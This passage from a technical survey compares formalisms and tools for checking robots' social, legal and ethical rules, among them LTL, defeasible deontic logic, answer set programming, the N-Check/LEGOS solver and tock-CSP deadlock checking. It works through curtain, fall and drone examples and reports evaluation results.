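Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the formulas. `F pers` means that the organisation will collect personal information at some point, which is quite different from being allowed to. They then wrote LTL formulas that classify the runs directly (the first is slightly simplified here):

```
fully compliant    G( order ∨ (¬pers ∧ ¬med) )
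weakly compliant   F( ¬order ∧ pers )
                   ∧ G( (¬order ∧ pers) ⇒ F destroy )
                   ∧ G( ¬order ⇒ ¬med )
violating          F( ¬order ∧ ( med ∨ (pers ∧ ¬F destroy) ) )
```

Every run falls into exactly one of the three classes. Governatori's example is in the "violating" class, because the organisation collects medical information without a court order. The "weakly compliant" class also distinguishes making up for a breach from obeying the rule, which a single accepting formula would not do.

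Governatori had conceded in his conclusion that the example defeats one LTL formalisation, not LTL itself. He thought a better one would be useless because people would first have to work out which runs are legal, and a specification derived from a system's own runs could never reveal a fault in that system. The second reason doesn't apply to the formulas in the reply, which are derived from the act rather than from any particular system, so a model checker could use them to find breaches in a robot that nobody has examined.

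The first half of the argument is stronger. Alechina and colleagues had to work out that "permitted to collect personal information" amounts to "has a court order". If an amendment also allowed collection with the patient's consent, an engineer would have to revise every formula in which `order` stands for the permission. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) makes a similar practical point, that LTL suits straightforward safety constraints but translating a normative system into it by hand is error-prone. The argument is therefore good evidence about the effort of writing and maintaining legal rules in LTL, but weak evidence about what LTL can express.

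Adding a deontic operator does not solve the problem by itself either. Governatori notes that his paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, which adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic. A puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 raises a similar problem. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and he doesn't go. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) recounts that standard deontic logic derives both a duty to tell them and a duty not to. The paper avoids this contradiction by treating norms as constraints that other information can pre-empt.

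### What "unless" means

Most SLEEC rules need exceptions far more often than remedies for breaches. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) asked what "unless" contributes to a rule's meaning. To many people, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she stays away if she is in Rome, but it does not logically imply this, because a speaker can add "though she may join remotely" without contradiction. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, Troquard and colleagues define "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ", which is logically equivalent to "φ or ψ, or both".

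A rule with a replacement response contains more information. "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" means "if not ψ, then φ, and if ψ, then χ". Troquard and colleagues apply this definition repeatedly to chains such as the following rule from a nursing home. When the user asks, the robot should open the curtains, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The compiled version is a list of ordinary implications:

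```
asked ∧ ¬undressed                 ⇒ must_open
asked ∧ undressed ∧ ¬distressed    ⇒ must_not_open ∧ must_explain
asked ∧ undressed ∧ distressed     ⇒ must_open
```

Each line includes the conditions of all earlier exceptions and excludes the next one. The compiled rule can grow with the square of the original's length, since later lines repeat earlier conditions.

The variable `must_open` stands for the duty to open the curtains, not the act of opening them. Classical logic can therefore separate "must" from "does" without a special operator, and a robot that neglects a duty causes no contradiction. But the logic has no built-in connection between `must_open` and `must_not_open`. If two rules produce both duties, a solver detects no conflict unless the engineer adds a formula that excludes the combination. The compiled rule also has no deadline. Troquard and colleagues leave it to a planner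 to get the curtains open at some later time.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object to reading "unless" as "or" because `p ∨ q ∨ r` is not equivalent to `(p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r)`. If p is the robot's duty and q and r are exceptions, the first formula cancels the duty when either exception holds, while the second cancels it only when both do. A bare chain of exceptions is therefore ambiguous, but this difference does not make either formula inconsistent. Troquard and colleagues also do not compile SLEEC rules into a bare chain of "or". Their "in which case" construction gives each exception its own response.

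Assadi and Inverardi prefer explicit if-then-else statements. Their version of the nursing-home rule tests whether the user is dressed, then whether the user is highly distressed. Once the user has asked, it gives the same decisions about the curtains as the compiled rule, but omits the explanation. Their general scheme, however, translates a rule "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into a statement that begins "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". If c₀ is the request, a program that follows the scheme literally opens the curtains after every request without checking the exceptions. The nursing-home version avoids this only because its first condition is that the user is dressed.

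The fuzzy part of their proposal is how a robot decides whether someone is dressed or distressed. A user might give trousers a value of 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and a dress 1, and set 0.8 as the threshold for being dressed. A shirt and trousers then pass with 0.9, but a sock and a hat, at 0.12 and 0.11, do not. Distress is also a matter of degree, based on age, heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature. These calculations could supply the value of a measure in any of the formalisms, so they do not determine how exceptions should combine.

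### Two exceptions in every combination

Getir Yaman and colleagues let the last applicable exception prevail, so a tock-CSP process for this rule would in effect test for distress first and consider the user's clothing only if there is none. The table compares the outcomes once the user has asked.

| User | Compiled rule | Last applicable exception prevails | General if–else scheme, taken literally |
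|---|---|---|---|
| dressed, calm | open | open | open |
| dressed, distressed | open | open | open |
| undressed, calm | keep closed and explain | keep closed and explain | open |
| undressed, distressed | open | open | open |

If the user has not asked, the compiled rule and the tock-CSP reading impose no duty.

The second and third columns agree only because the second exception has the same response as the original rule. If the stakeholders changed that exception's response to calling a carer, the columns would differ for a user who is dressed but highly distressed. The compiled rule would still open the curtains, because it checks for distress only if the user is undressed. If the last applicable exception prevailed, the robot would call a carer. Troquard and colleagues mention in a note that one could bracket the chain differently. A team moving a rule from one tool to another should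 therefore test the case in which only the later exception holds.

Troquard and colleagues also found that deciding whether a set of rules entails a given duty for a robot is coNP-complete. A single assignment of truth values that satisfies the rules but not the duty shows that the duty does not follow, and a computer can check such an assignment quickly. Ruling out every such assignment may take exponential time in the worst case. The problem remains as hard when the conditions are simple, because any clause "p or q or r" can be written as the rule "if not p then r, unless q", and such clauses can encode hard logical problems. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if every condition is a negated variable and every duty an unnegated one. These worst-case results give little indication of how long a solver would take on a few dozen rules.

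The same paper implements the curtain rule in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the sets of facts that a program supports. With descriptive names and without the duty to explain, the rules look like this:

```
must_open(Item)     :- asked(User,Item), dressed(User).
must_open(Item)     :- asked(User,Item), distressed(User), not dressed(User).
must_not_open(Item) :- asked(User,Item), not distressed(User), not dressed(User).
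```

The symbol `:-` means "if", so the first line creates a duty to open an item if the user has asked for this and is dressed. In ASP, `not dressed(User)` means the program cannot establish that the user is dressed. If the clothing detector fails and reports nothing, the program treats the user as undressed. Classical logic leaves open whether the user is dressed, and without information about distress it derives neither duty. Keeping the curtains closed is a sensible default, but under the same convention the program treats the user as calm when the distress reading is missing, which is harder to defend.

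### Rules with priorities

Defeasible deontic logic is the main alternative for norms with many exceptions and remedies. "Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a conclusion. As Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, set it out, a theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a priority relation between rules. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its conditions, whereas that of a defeasible rule follows unless a conflicting rule of higher priority applies. A subscript shows whether the rule creates an obligation (O) or a permission (P). Without the explanation, the curtain rule could look like this:

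```
r1:  asked                          ⇒O  open
r2:  asked, undressed               ⇒O  ¬open
r3:  asked, undressed, distressed   ⇒O  open
     r2 > r1,   r3 > r2
```

For a calm, undressed user, r1 and r2 both apply, and r2 defeats r1. If the user is also distressed, r3 defeats r2. An exception that only cancels a duty is written as a permission, so the earlier rule `unless underDressed` would become `undressed ⇒P ¬open`. The robot may then leave the curtains closed but has no duty to do so.

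The operator ⊗ specifies which duty applies when another is breached. The care home could write `⇒O ¬enter ⊗ alert`, which creates a duty to stay out and, if the facts show that the robot has entered, a duty to alert the nurse.

Priorities save little work in a single chain of exceptions, since a compiler can produce the ordered conditions automatically. They help more when an exception comes from a different law or a later amendment, because the rule's author can add a new rule and a priority without rewriting the original. Troquard and colleagues accept that specialised logics are valuable for complex norms, but argue that the SLEEC pattern does not need them, which seems right for the curtain rule.

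### Planning under a small set of laws

Waldner and colleagues tested defeasible deontic logic with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. One rule bans the centre cell. A yellow sign requires the robot to take the cube to a check-in cell first, and a green sign then permits it to enter the centre. If the cube is in the centre illegally, a compensatory duty requires the robot to move it out. Before each push, a learned model predicts where the cube will end up, and the logic is then used to check whether that position would be legal.

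The robot attempted eight tasks in 50 variations each. An agent that discarded any plan with a predicted violation kept the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as an agent that ignored the laws. The law-abiding agent reached the goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the other agent. It took 7.4% of its opportunities to move the cube into the centre when the ban applied, and 53.5% when the green sign allowed the move.

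The experiment showed that enforcing the rules changed the robot's behaviour. It did not include a planner with the same rules written in LTL, so it does not show that defeasible deontic logic enforces them better than another formalism would.

Most of the remaining violations came from perception errors. The same laws and planner achieved 93% compliance when given the cube's true position instead of a predicted one. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the original agent's compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. Perception errors also triggered the compensatory duty. It arose 129 times for the law-abiding agent, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre.

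In another test, the experimenters added a law and reset the sign in the middle of each run. This left the cube in the centre, where it was no longer allowed, in 152 of 400 runs. In 112 of these, the change had withdrawn a permission the robot held. Under the compensatory duty, the robot moved the cube out by the next time step in 114 of the 152 runs. Under a plain ban, all 152 would have counted as violations, and the robot would have had no instruction about what to do next.

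Even the ban on the centre cell needed interpretation. Compliance with it ranged from 65.5% to 97.8% for the same agent in the same runs, depending on whether the scorer looked at the cube's centre or its whole area, and at its entire path or only its resting positions. The choice of logic doesn't settle which interpretation to use. Evaluating the logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds per action for the planner.

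### The checking tools at stake

A team that switches to defeasible deontic logic gains explicit permissions, priorities and duties that still apply after a breach, but loses most of the tool support for SLEEC rules. Calinescu and colleagues name two checking methods, tock-CSP and LEGOS-SLEEC, and both start from rules in the SLEEC language. A reasoner for defeasible deontic logic derives the duties that follow from a given set of facts, but it does not by itself search all possible traces for a situation that the robot cannot leave without breaking a rule.

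Some conflicts that a checker reports may also be intentional. In the robot-arm experiment, a red sign creates a duty to enter the centre while the ban on entering remains, and neither rule has priority. A satisfiability check would report a conflict, but Waldner and colleagues create it deliberately. The resulting permissions to enter and to stay out together trigger a rule that stops the robot.

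Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, note that researchers have extended defeasible logic with time but have not yet implemented a theorem prover for the extension. Their own logic combines temporal operators with separate facts for what happens, what is obligatory and what is forbidden. It can express that someone who breaks quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month, and that the duty to quarantine continues after the first breach. To distinguish a genuine dilemma from a conflict that follows a breach, it allows the same act to be both obligatory and forbidden only if the agent has already violated the duty or the ban.

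Soldà and colleagues also translate a restricted part of their logic into LTL formulas of polynomial size, which allows the use of temporal-logic tools. They say this part covers all the examples in their paper. The translation represents "q is obligatory" as a separate proposition from q, which avoids the confusion between "may" and "will" in Governatori's formulas. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for the restricted part but EXPSPACE-complete for the full logic, and so much harder in the worst case. They plan to implement the logic using an existing solver for temporal answer set programs.

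## Checking a whole rule set with first-order logic

LEGOS-SLEEC checks rule sets with the N-Check method, which Feng and colleagues published in 2024. The tool rewrites the rules in normal form, translates them into FOL* and sends a query for each possible fault to the LEGOS solver. It then translates the solver's answer back into the language of the rules. Because every query can use the whole rule set, the tool can find faults that involve three or more rules.

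### Faults as satisfiability queries

Let R be a rule set and L(R) the set of traces that obey every rule in R. L(R) is never empty, because a trace in which nothing happens triggers no rule and so breaks none. Using a solver to check whether the rules have a solution would therefore reveal nothing. N-Check adds what Feng and colleagues call a fact, a statement that something in particular happens. The fact `exists e and p while response` means that event e occurs when condition p holds, and that the robot then gives the response. With `while not response`, the robot fails to give it.

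Four of the faults then need only one query each. In the table, R∖r is the rule set without rule r, and ∩ gives the traces that two sets share.

| Fault | Traces the solver looks for | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Rule r is in vacuous conflict | L(R) ∩ L(r's trigger occurs) | there are none |
| Rule r is redundant | L(R∖r) ∩ L(r's trigger occurs but its response fails) | there are none |
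| R is over-restrictive for a purpose p | L(R) ∩ L(p) | there are none |
| R is insufficient against a concern c | L(R) ∩ L(c) | there is at least one |

A rule r is redundant if deleting it would admit no new trace. Any new trace would have to obey all the other rules and break r, so the redundancy query checks whether such a trace exists. For ALMI's 39 rules, N-Check needs 39 queries for vacuous conflict, 39 for redundancy and one for each purpose and concern.

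### The curtain rules minute by minute

Feng and colleagues illustrate the first two faults with the curtain rule, which they number r5, and three others:

```
r5   when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
       then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
r6   when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain unless underDressed
r7   when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
r8   when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
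```

If r5 and r8 are the only rules and a dressed user asks at minute 0, r5 requires the robot to open the curtains between minutes 0 and 30, but r8 forbids this from minute 0 to minute 40. The solver therefore finds no trace that triggers r5 and obeys both rules, so r5 is in vacuous conflict. Rule r8 is not in vacuous conflict, because when the user is underdressed, r5 creates no duty, and a robot that leaves the curtains closed for forty minutes obeys both rules. So r5 isn't necessarily the rule to change, even if the report lists only r5.

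To test whether r5 is redundant given r6 and r7, the solver looks for a trace that obeys r6 and r7 but in which a dressed user asks at minute 0 and the curtains stay closed until after minute 30. No such trace exists, because r6 requires the robot to signal at minute 0 and r7 then requires it to open the curtains by minute 20. So r5 is redundant. If the stakeholders raise the limit in r7 above 30 minutes, r5 becomes necessary. With a limit of 40 minutes, for example, the robot can signal at minute 0 and open the curtains at minute 35, which obeys r6 and r7 but breaks r5.

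This result depends on reading the missing time limit in r6 as zero. Under the tock-CSP semantics, the robot could wait fifteen minutes before signalling. It could then open the curtains at minute 35 even with the original r7, and r5 would not be redundant.

A redundancy report also applies to only one deletion at a time. Two identical rules are both redundant, but deleting both would remove the duty. The stakeholders therefore need to rerun the check after each deletion.

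Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restrictiveness with two rules about a fall. The robot must call support within 10 minutes of the fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The stakeholders also want it to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes. After a fall at minute 0, the robot must call by minute 10 and leave by minute 25, so no trace that satisfies both rules serves this purpose. A limit of 21 minutes in the second rule would be enough, because the robot could call at minute 10 and leave at minute 31.

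The test for insufficiency works in reverse, because finding a trace now means that the rules allow a concern to occur. Since r5 bans nothing, it cannot prevent the concern `exists OpenCurtain and underDressed`. The solver can return a trace with a single event, in which the curtain opens without a request. If the stakeholders then add a rule that bans opening for thirty minutes after an underdressed user's request, the same trace still obeys the rules because it contains no request.

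The solver does not determine whether a fact describes something good or bad. Feng and colleagues treat the same fact, that a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, as a privacy concern in one example and as a desirable behaviour in another. Under r5, the robot can open the curtains two minutes after the request. This trace shows a gap in the rules when the fact is a concern, and shows that the purpose is achievable when the fact is a desirable behaviour.

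### An unresponsive person on the floor

Calinescu and colleagues describe a more serious case of over-restrictiveness in ALMI's rule R3, which bans the emergency call if the person on the floor does not assent. The measure `humanAssents` is false both for someone who refuses help and for someone who cannot answer, so R3 also forbids the call when the person is unconscious and may need it most.

To find the fault, stakeholders could write the purpose as `exists HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. The solver would report that no accepted trace satisfies it. The paper's repaired rule, R3', adds a measure, `userResponsive`, and applies the ban only to a person who responds but does not assent. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person responds. R3' also shortens the ban to one minute, which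 is meant to resolve a separate conflict with R2, the smoke-alarm rule.

The check can miss the fault if the purpose is worded differently. Suppose someone had written `exists HumanOnFloor and not userResponsive while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` and checked it against the original R3. The solver could have satisfied all the formulas with an unresponsive person who assents, because nothing in them excludes that combination. A person has to add, either in the purpose or as an extra formula, that someone who cannot respond cannot assent.

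### Conflicts that arise only in some situations

Two rules can each be harmless when triggered alone and still trap the robot when their triggers come in an unlucky order. Feng and colleagues show this with a variant of r5 and a rule about calling support:

```
r5'  when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
       then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
r11  when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
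```

Suppose the robot calls support at minute 1 and has not opened the curtains by minute 11, when a dressed user asks for them.

```
minute              1         11                            41
r11  opening due    |---------------------------------------|
r5'  opening banned           |xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx|
```

The robot has broken no rule so far, but the ban now covers every minute left for the duty. If the request had come at minute 10, the ban would have ended at minute 40 and the robot could have opened the curtains at minute 41. The robot could also have avoided the conflict by opening them before the request. Neither rule is in vacuous conflict, because many accepted traces trigger one without the other.

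Formally, a situation for rule r is a complete record of the past that ends when r's trigger occurs. The situation may also include some later measure readings. Rule r is in situational conflict if the record breaks no rule and no continuation with those readings obeys all the rules. The situation fixes no later events, because the conflict must be unavoidable whatever the robot does. A continuation counts even if it depends on favorable behavior by the environment, so this test is more lenient than realizability, which requires a strategy that works whatever the environment does.

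A satisfiability query checks whether some trace exists. Here the solver would have to find a situation and show that every continuation of it fails, which is an "exists, for all" problem about traces. N-Check avoids this by looking for a warning sign that can appear in a single trace. It can do this because every duty and ban in the SLEEC language covers one unbroken stretch of time.

An obligation is active if a rule has triggered it and the robot has neither fulfilled nor violated it yet. Feng and colleagues call an active obligation forced if the robot has no other way left to satisfy the rule. A duty is blocked if a forced ban on the same event lasts at least until the duty's deadline. A ban is blocked if a forced duty for the same event is due by the time the ban ends. In the diagram, the duty and the ban both end at minute 41 and neither rule has a fallback, so each obligation is forced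 and blocks the other. If r11 had a fallback that let the robot miss the deadline and inform a carer instead, the duty to open the curtains would not be forced.

These definitions are circular because whether one obligation is blocked depends on whether another is forced, and vice versa. Writing out all the dependencies in advance would make the formula exponentially larger. N-Check instead represents "this obligation is blocked" as an object in FOL*, and LEGOS expands its definition only when the search needs it.

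Every conflict that N-Check finds in this way is real, but it does not find them all. It misses what Feng and colleagues call transitive situational conflicts, which come from obligations that only arise later. The following rules are a simpler variant of their abstract example:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 5 minutes
when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 3 minutes
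when DressingRequest    then DressingStarted within 3 minutes
when DressingStarted    then not OpenCurtain within 5 minutes
```

If both requests come at minute 0, the robot must open the curtains at minute 4 or 5. It must also start dressing the user by minute 3, and the new ban covers both minutes 4 and 5 whenever dressing starts. A conflict is therefore certain at minute 0, but no obligation is blocked yet because the only active ban ends at minute 3. N-Check would still report the last rule, because its ban is blocked once dressing starts. The stakeholders would learn that the rules can conflict, but not that the two requests had already made the conflict unavoidable.

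For situational conflicts, a result without any issues proves only that no response is blocked at the moment its rule is triggered. Feng and colleagues therefore claim too much about these conflicts when they describe such a result as a proof that the rules have no issues.

The same definitions show a remaining problem in ALMI's revised rules. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at 0 seconds, and at 90 seconds, before the robot has called support, a responsive person falls and refuses help. R2 requires the robot to call by 120 seconds, but R3' forbids the call until 150 seconds. Shortening the ban to one minute resolves the conflict when the fall comes before the alarm, but not when the fall comes more than a minute after the alarm. A robot that calls immediately after every smoke alarm would avoid this conflict. If the stakeholders cannot rely on the robot to do so, R3' needs an exception for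 fires.

### How LEGOS searches for a trace

*Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) presents LEGOS as a way to test system requirements against the law. In its running example, a data centre must not access health information that is inaccurate or out of date. The data centre's requirements restrict how soon it may update a value but not how soon it may collect the same data again. This gap allows a counterexample and can be closed by forbidding repeated collection.

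They write such requirements in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds quantifiers over data to MTL, and translate them into FOL*. Satisfiability in this temporal logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every query. Limiting the number of objects in a solution makes it decidable. With a fixed collection of objects, "for every" becomes a long "and", "there is" becomes a long "or", and a standard solver for formulas with arithmetic (LEGOS uses Z3) can check the result. But with n objects and quantifiers nested k deep, the formula grows roughly as n to the power k, so 50 objects and three nested quantifiers give 125,000 combinations.

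LEGOS therefore starts with no objects and no rules, only the fact, and adds what it needs. In each round it builds two versions of the problem:

- The relaxed version may invent new objects for "there is", but applies "for every" only to objects already in the collection. If even this version has no solution, the full problem has none, whatever the number of objects.
- The strict version requires every invented object to match one in the collection. If it has a solution, LEGOS tests that solution against all the rules. It returns the solution if it passes, and otherwise adds a rule that the solution breaks and starts another round.

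If the relaxed version has a solution and the strict one does not, the collection is too small, so LEGOS adds the objects from the relaxed solution to it.

The redundancy check for r5, with the limit in r7 raised to 40 minutes, shows how this works in outline:

1. The fact requires a request from a dressed user and no opening for thirty minutes. LEGOS adds a request, at minute 0, and a measure record.
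2. The trace with only these objects satisfies the fact but breaks r6, because the robot doesn't signal. LEGOS adds r6 to the problem and a signal to the collection.
3. The new trace breaks r7, because no opening follows the signal. LEGOS adds r7 and an opening.
4. The opening must come after minute 30 and by minute 40. LEGOS finds a time, such as minute 35, and returns the trace, so r5 is not redundant.

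With the original limit of 20 minutes, the opening in the last step would have to come both after minute 30 and by minute 20. The relaxed version therefore has no solution, so LEGOS can report that no trace of any length exists. It can do this without using r8 or any other rule that the trace happens to obey.

The bound limits the number of objects in the solution, not the time that the trace covers, so two events a year apart count as two objects. LEGOS returns a solution, UNSAT if no solution exists, or "bounded-UNSAT" if there is none within the bound but a larger one might exist. After a bounded-UNSAT answer, a search with a larger bound may find a solution or show that none exists. In a system that monitors COVID patients at home, one property gave bounded-UNSAT with a bound of ten objects and UNSAT when the experimenters increased the bound and the data ranges tenfold. For another property,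 the larger setting revealed a counterexample with 16 objects.

In 72 runs on four case studies, LEGOS found 31 solutions and gave 36 UNSAT and five bounded-UNSAT answers. Most UNSAT answers took less than three seconds. The slowest run took 32 minutes to find a smallest solution, which had 29 objects. Its query was about deleting health data whose deletion cost rises over time. A heuristic that does not guarantee the smallest solution found one of the same size in 14 seconds. In a fifth case study, on air-traffic control, LEGOS and the model checker nuXmv both found no violation of any of the six properties, in less than two seconds each.

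Finite traces cause a problem for duties that never end. Suppose a robot must finish each patrol within an hour and start the next within an hour of finishing, with short bans that keep a start and a finish from coinciding. A robot that patrols forever would obey these rules, but every finite trace that contains a patrol ends with a duty unmet. By the published definition, the patrol rules are therefore in vacuous conflict. LEGOS would keep adding patrols until it reached the bound, then return bounded-UNSAT. Stakeholders who see this answer should check for such a loop before concluding that the rules contradict each other.

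### From a proof to the clauses that cause a fault

When LEGOS finds no solution, it produces a proof in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on. Feng and colleagues use the proof to identify the parts of the rules that caused the result. Their example has two rules with the same trigger and response, and only the rule with the longer deadline has an extra condition. With concrete events in place of their letters, the rules could be:

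```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 10 minutes
when UserFallen and userAlone then SupportCalled within 20 minutes
```

To show that the second rule is redundant, the solver assumes that the robot obeys the first and breaks the second. A simplified proof follows.

| Step | Statement | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every fall has a call 0 to 10 minutes later. | first rule |
| 2 | Some fall, with the user alone, has no call 0 to 20 minutes later. | breach of the second rule |
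| 3 | Call this fall f. No call comes 0 to 20 minutes after f. | 2 |
| 4 | Some call c comes 0 to 10 minutes after f. | 1, 3 |
| 5 | The call c does not come 0 to 20 minutes after f. | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Contradiction | 4, 5 |

The tool works backwards from the contradiction and discards every step and dependency not needed to derive it. It then highlights the triggers, conditions, response events and deadlines that remain. Here it would highlight both triggers, both calls and both deadlines, but not `userAlone`, because the contradiction does not depend on whether the user is alone. The stakeholders can see that changing this condition would not make the second rule useful.

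The report also leaves out any rule that the proof does not use. For the redundant curtain rule, it lists r5, r6 and r7 with the relevant clauses highlighted. A rule may be redundant or in conflict for several reasons, but one proof gives only one sufficient cause, so repairing the highlighted clauses may lead to another report.

An insufficiency needs no proof, because the trace shows how the unwanted behaviour can happen. For a situational conflict, the tool combines the two methods. It takes the situation from a solution, adds it to the rules as facts and runs the solver again. The second run confirms that no continuation exists, and its proof supplies the clauses to highlight.

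LEGOS-SLEEC uses a separate component for proof analysis, which Feng, Marsso and Chechik (2024) describe in *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects*. The tool's first version still overwhelmed some users because it listed every measure at every moment of a trace. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC*, the new version shows only the measures in the conflicting rules, which for one ALMI conflict meant three instead of fifteen. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved conflicts faster with the new version. However, each used the two versions on different cases, and the new version also completes rule text automatically, so this small test provides little evidence about the effect of the shorter display alone.

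For insufficiencies, the new version also lists rules that mention the same events as the concern. The testers found this useful when the list had three rules, but a list of nine was not much better than reading the whole file.

### Results for nine rule sets

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on rules for nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small mixed teams and reviewed them by hand before running the tool. The number after a plus sign is the number of findings that the stakeholders judged spurious.

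| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficiencies | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, home-care robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 30.0 |
| ASPEN, forest protection | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 25.3 |
| AutoCar, self-driving car | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 27.7 |
| BSN, health monitoring | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 46.0 |
| DressAssist, dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 3 | 20.3 |
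| CSI-Cobot, factory robot | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 + 1 | 25.3 |
| DAISY, emergency-department triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 30.4 |
| DPA, data-processing agreements | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21.4 |
| SafeSCAD, driver attention | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 + 1 | 42.4 |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 + 6 | |

The tool found no vacuous conflicts, and an older tool, AutoCheck, gave the same result. Feng and colleagues think the manual review had probably removed any. The situational conflicts were harder to see because each involved two or three rules and arose only under particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures. Every analysis took less than a minute on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

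The sources disagree on the number of issues. The table adds up to 68 genuine issues, but the preprint's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs adds up to 63. The repair table has five fewer than the first table because it lists 11 issues instead of 15 for AutoCar and one instead of two for DressAssist. The later tool paper mentions only 40 issues for the same number of rules. None of these sources explains the discrepancies. The counts by type are the most useful, because the preprint's text and table agree on them.

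More than half of the 68 issues are insufficiencies, and their number depends on how many concerns the stakeholders listed. All six spurious findings were also insufficiencies, and came from concerns worded too generally. Findings of over-restrictiveness depend in the same way on which purposes are listed. The table shows none for ALMI, yet Calinescu and colleagues later described the fault in R3. The two papers may have used different versions of the rules, but in either case the check would miss the fault if the team never listed "help an unconscious person" as a purpose.

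Of the changes the stakeholders made to repair the rules, 60% added a rule, 23% refined an existing one, 10% deleted rules and 7% merged them. One issue in the driver-attention system was too complex for them to resolve. They said they would have liked suggestions for repairs, and that using the tool from the start instead of the manual review would have saved at least ten hours.

All the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, and Feng and colleagues list this as a threat to validity. To reduce it, they kept the people who wrote the rules separate from those who developed the method. They also acknowledge that nine case studies are few, that the feedback may be biased and that they ran no controlled comparison with manual checking. The evaluation is good evidence that mixed teams can use the reports and that most findings are genuine. It doesn't measure what share of the faults the tool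 found, because nobody planted known errors in the rules or had an independent list to compare with.

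## Checking a rule set with process algebra and with temporal logic

N-Check finds faults by using a solver to search for a trace. SLEEC-TK, the tock-CSP tool, runs two rule processes in parallel, and FDR explores everything the pair can do. If the pair can deadlock, the rules conflict.

### Conflicts as deadlocks

Getir Yaman and colleagues demonstrate the check with two rules for a firefighting drone:

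```
RuleA   when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25
          then GoHome within 1 minute
Rule3   when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

1. The tool compares the events that the two rules mention. Rules with no event in common cannot interfere with each other, so it skips such pairs. These two share `GoHome`.
2. It composes the two processes in parallel and synchronises them on the shared events. `GoHome` can then happen only if both processes accept it.
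3. It adds an environment process, which supplies the measures and ensures that both rules work with the same values.
4. FDR searches the result for a deadlock, a state in which no event can happen, not even a tock. A second search looks for a timed deadlock, in which time can pass but nothing else can ever happen.

For these rules, FDR returns a counterexample trace, with one tock per second: `BatteryCritical`, `temperature.20`, 13 tocks, `SoundAlarm` and 47 tocks. A minute has passed since the battery warning, so RuleA refuses another tock and accepts only `GoHome`. Rule3 has over four minutes of its ban left and accepts only tocks. Time does not stop for a real drone, so the deadlock means that whatever the drone does next breaks one of the rules.

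Rules without deadlines can block each other while time continues to pass. In another example from the same paper, a critical battery triggers two rules when a person is nearby and the temperature is 33 degrees. One rule requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound its alarm. Each rule mentions the other's event in a branch that does not apply, so its process refuses that event until its own response has occurred. FDR reports this as a timed deadlock. Under Feng and colleagues' semantics, the rules do not conflict, because a drone can obey both by doing both things at once. Stakeholders who see a timed deadlock should therefore check whether the two responses exclude each other.

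The environment process has a limitation too. In the published equations, it stores the first reading of each measure and repeats that value from then on. Consider two rules about curtains:

```
when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
  unless underDressed
when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed
  then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

If the user is dressed when the robot calls support at minute 0, the curtains must open by minute 40. If the user has undressed by minute 15 and then asks for the curtains, the ban on opening them lasts until minute 45. The equations exclude this conflict because the second rule would receive the old reading. Getir Yaman and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that measures can change in every time unit in their implementation, so the tool may find conflicts that the equations miss. A team could check this by running these two rules.

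### Why the rules do not use the usual CSP style

A CSP specification usually accepts any event it does not cover. For example, a rule about emergency calls would accept `FetchIngredients` at any time. This is convenient for testing a robot, which does many things the rule does not cover. Getir Yaman and colleagues say that this style suits verification by refinement but does not easily support checks for conflicts and redundancy.

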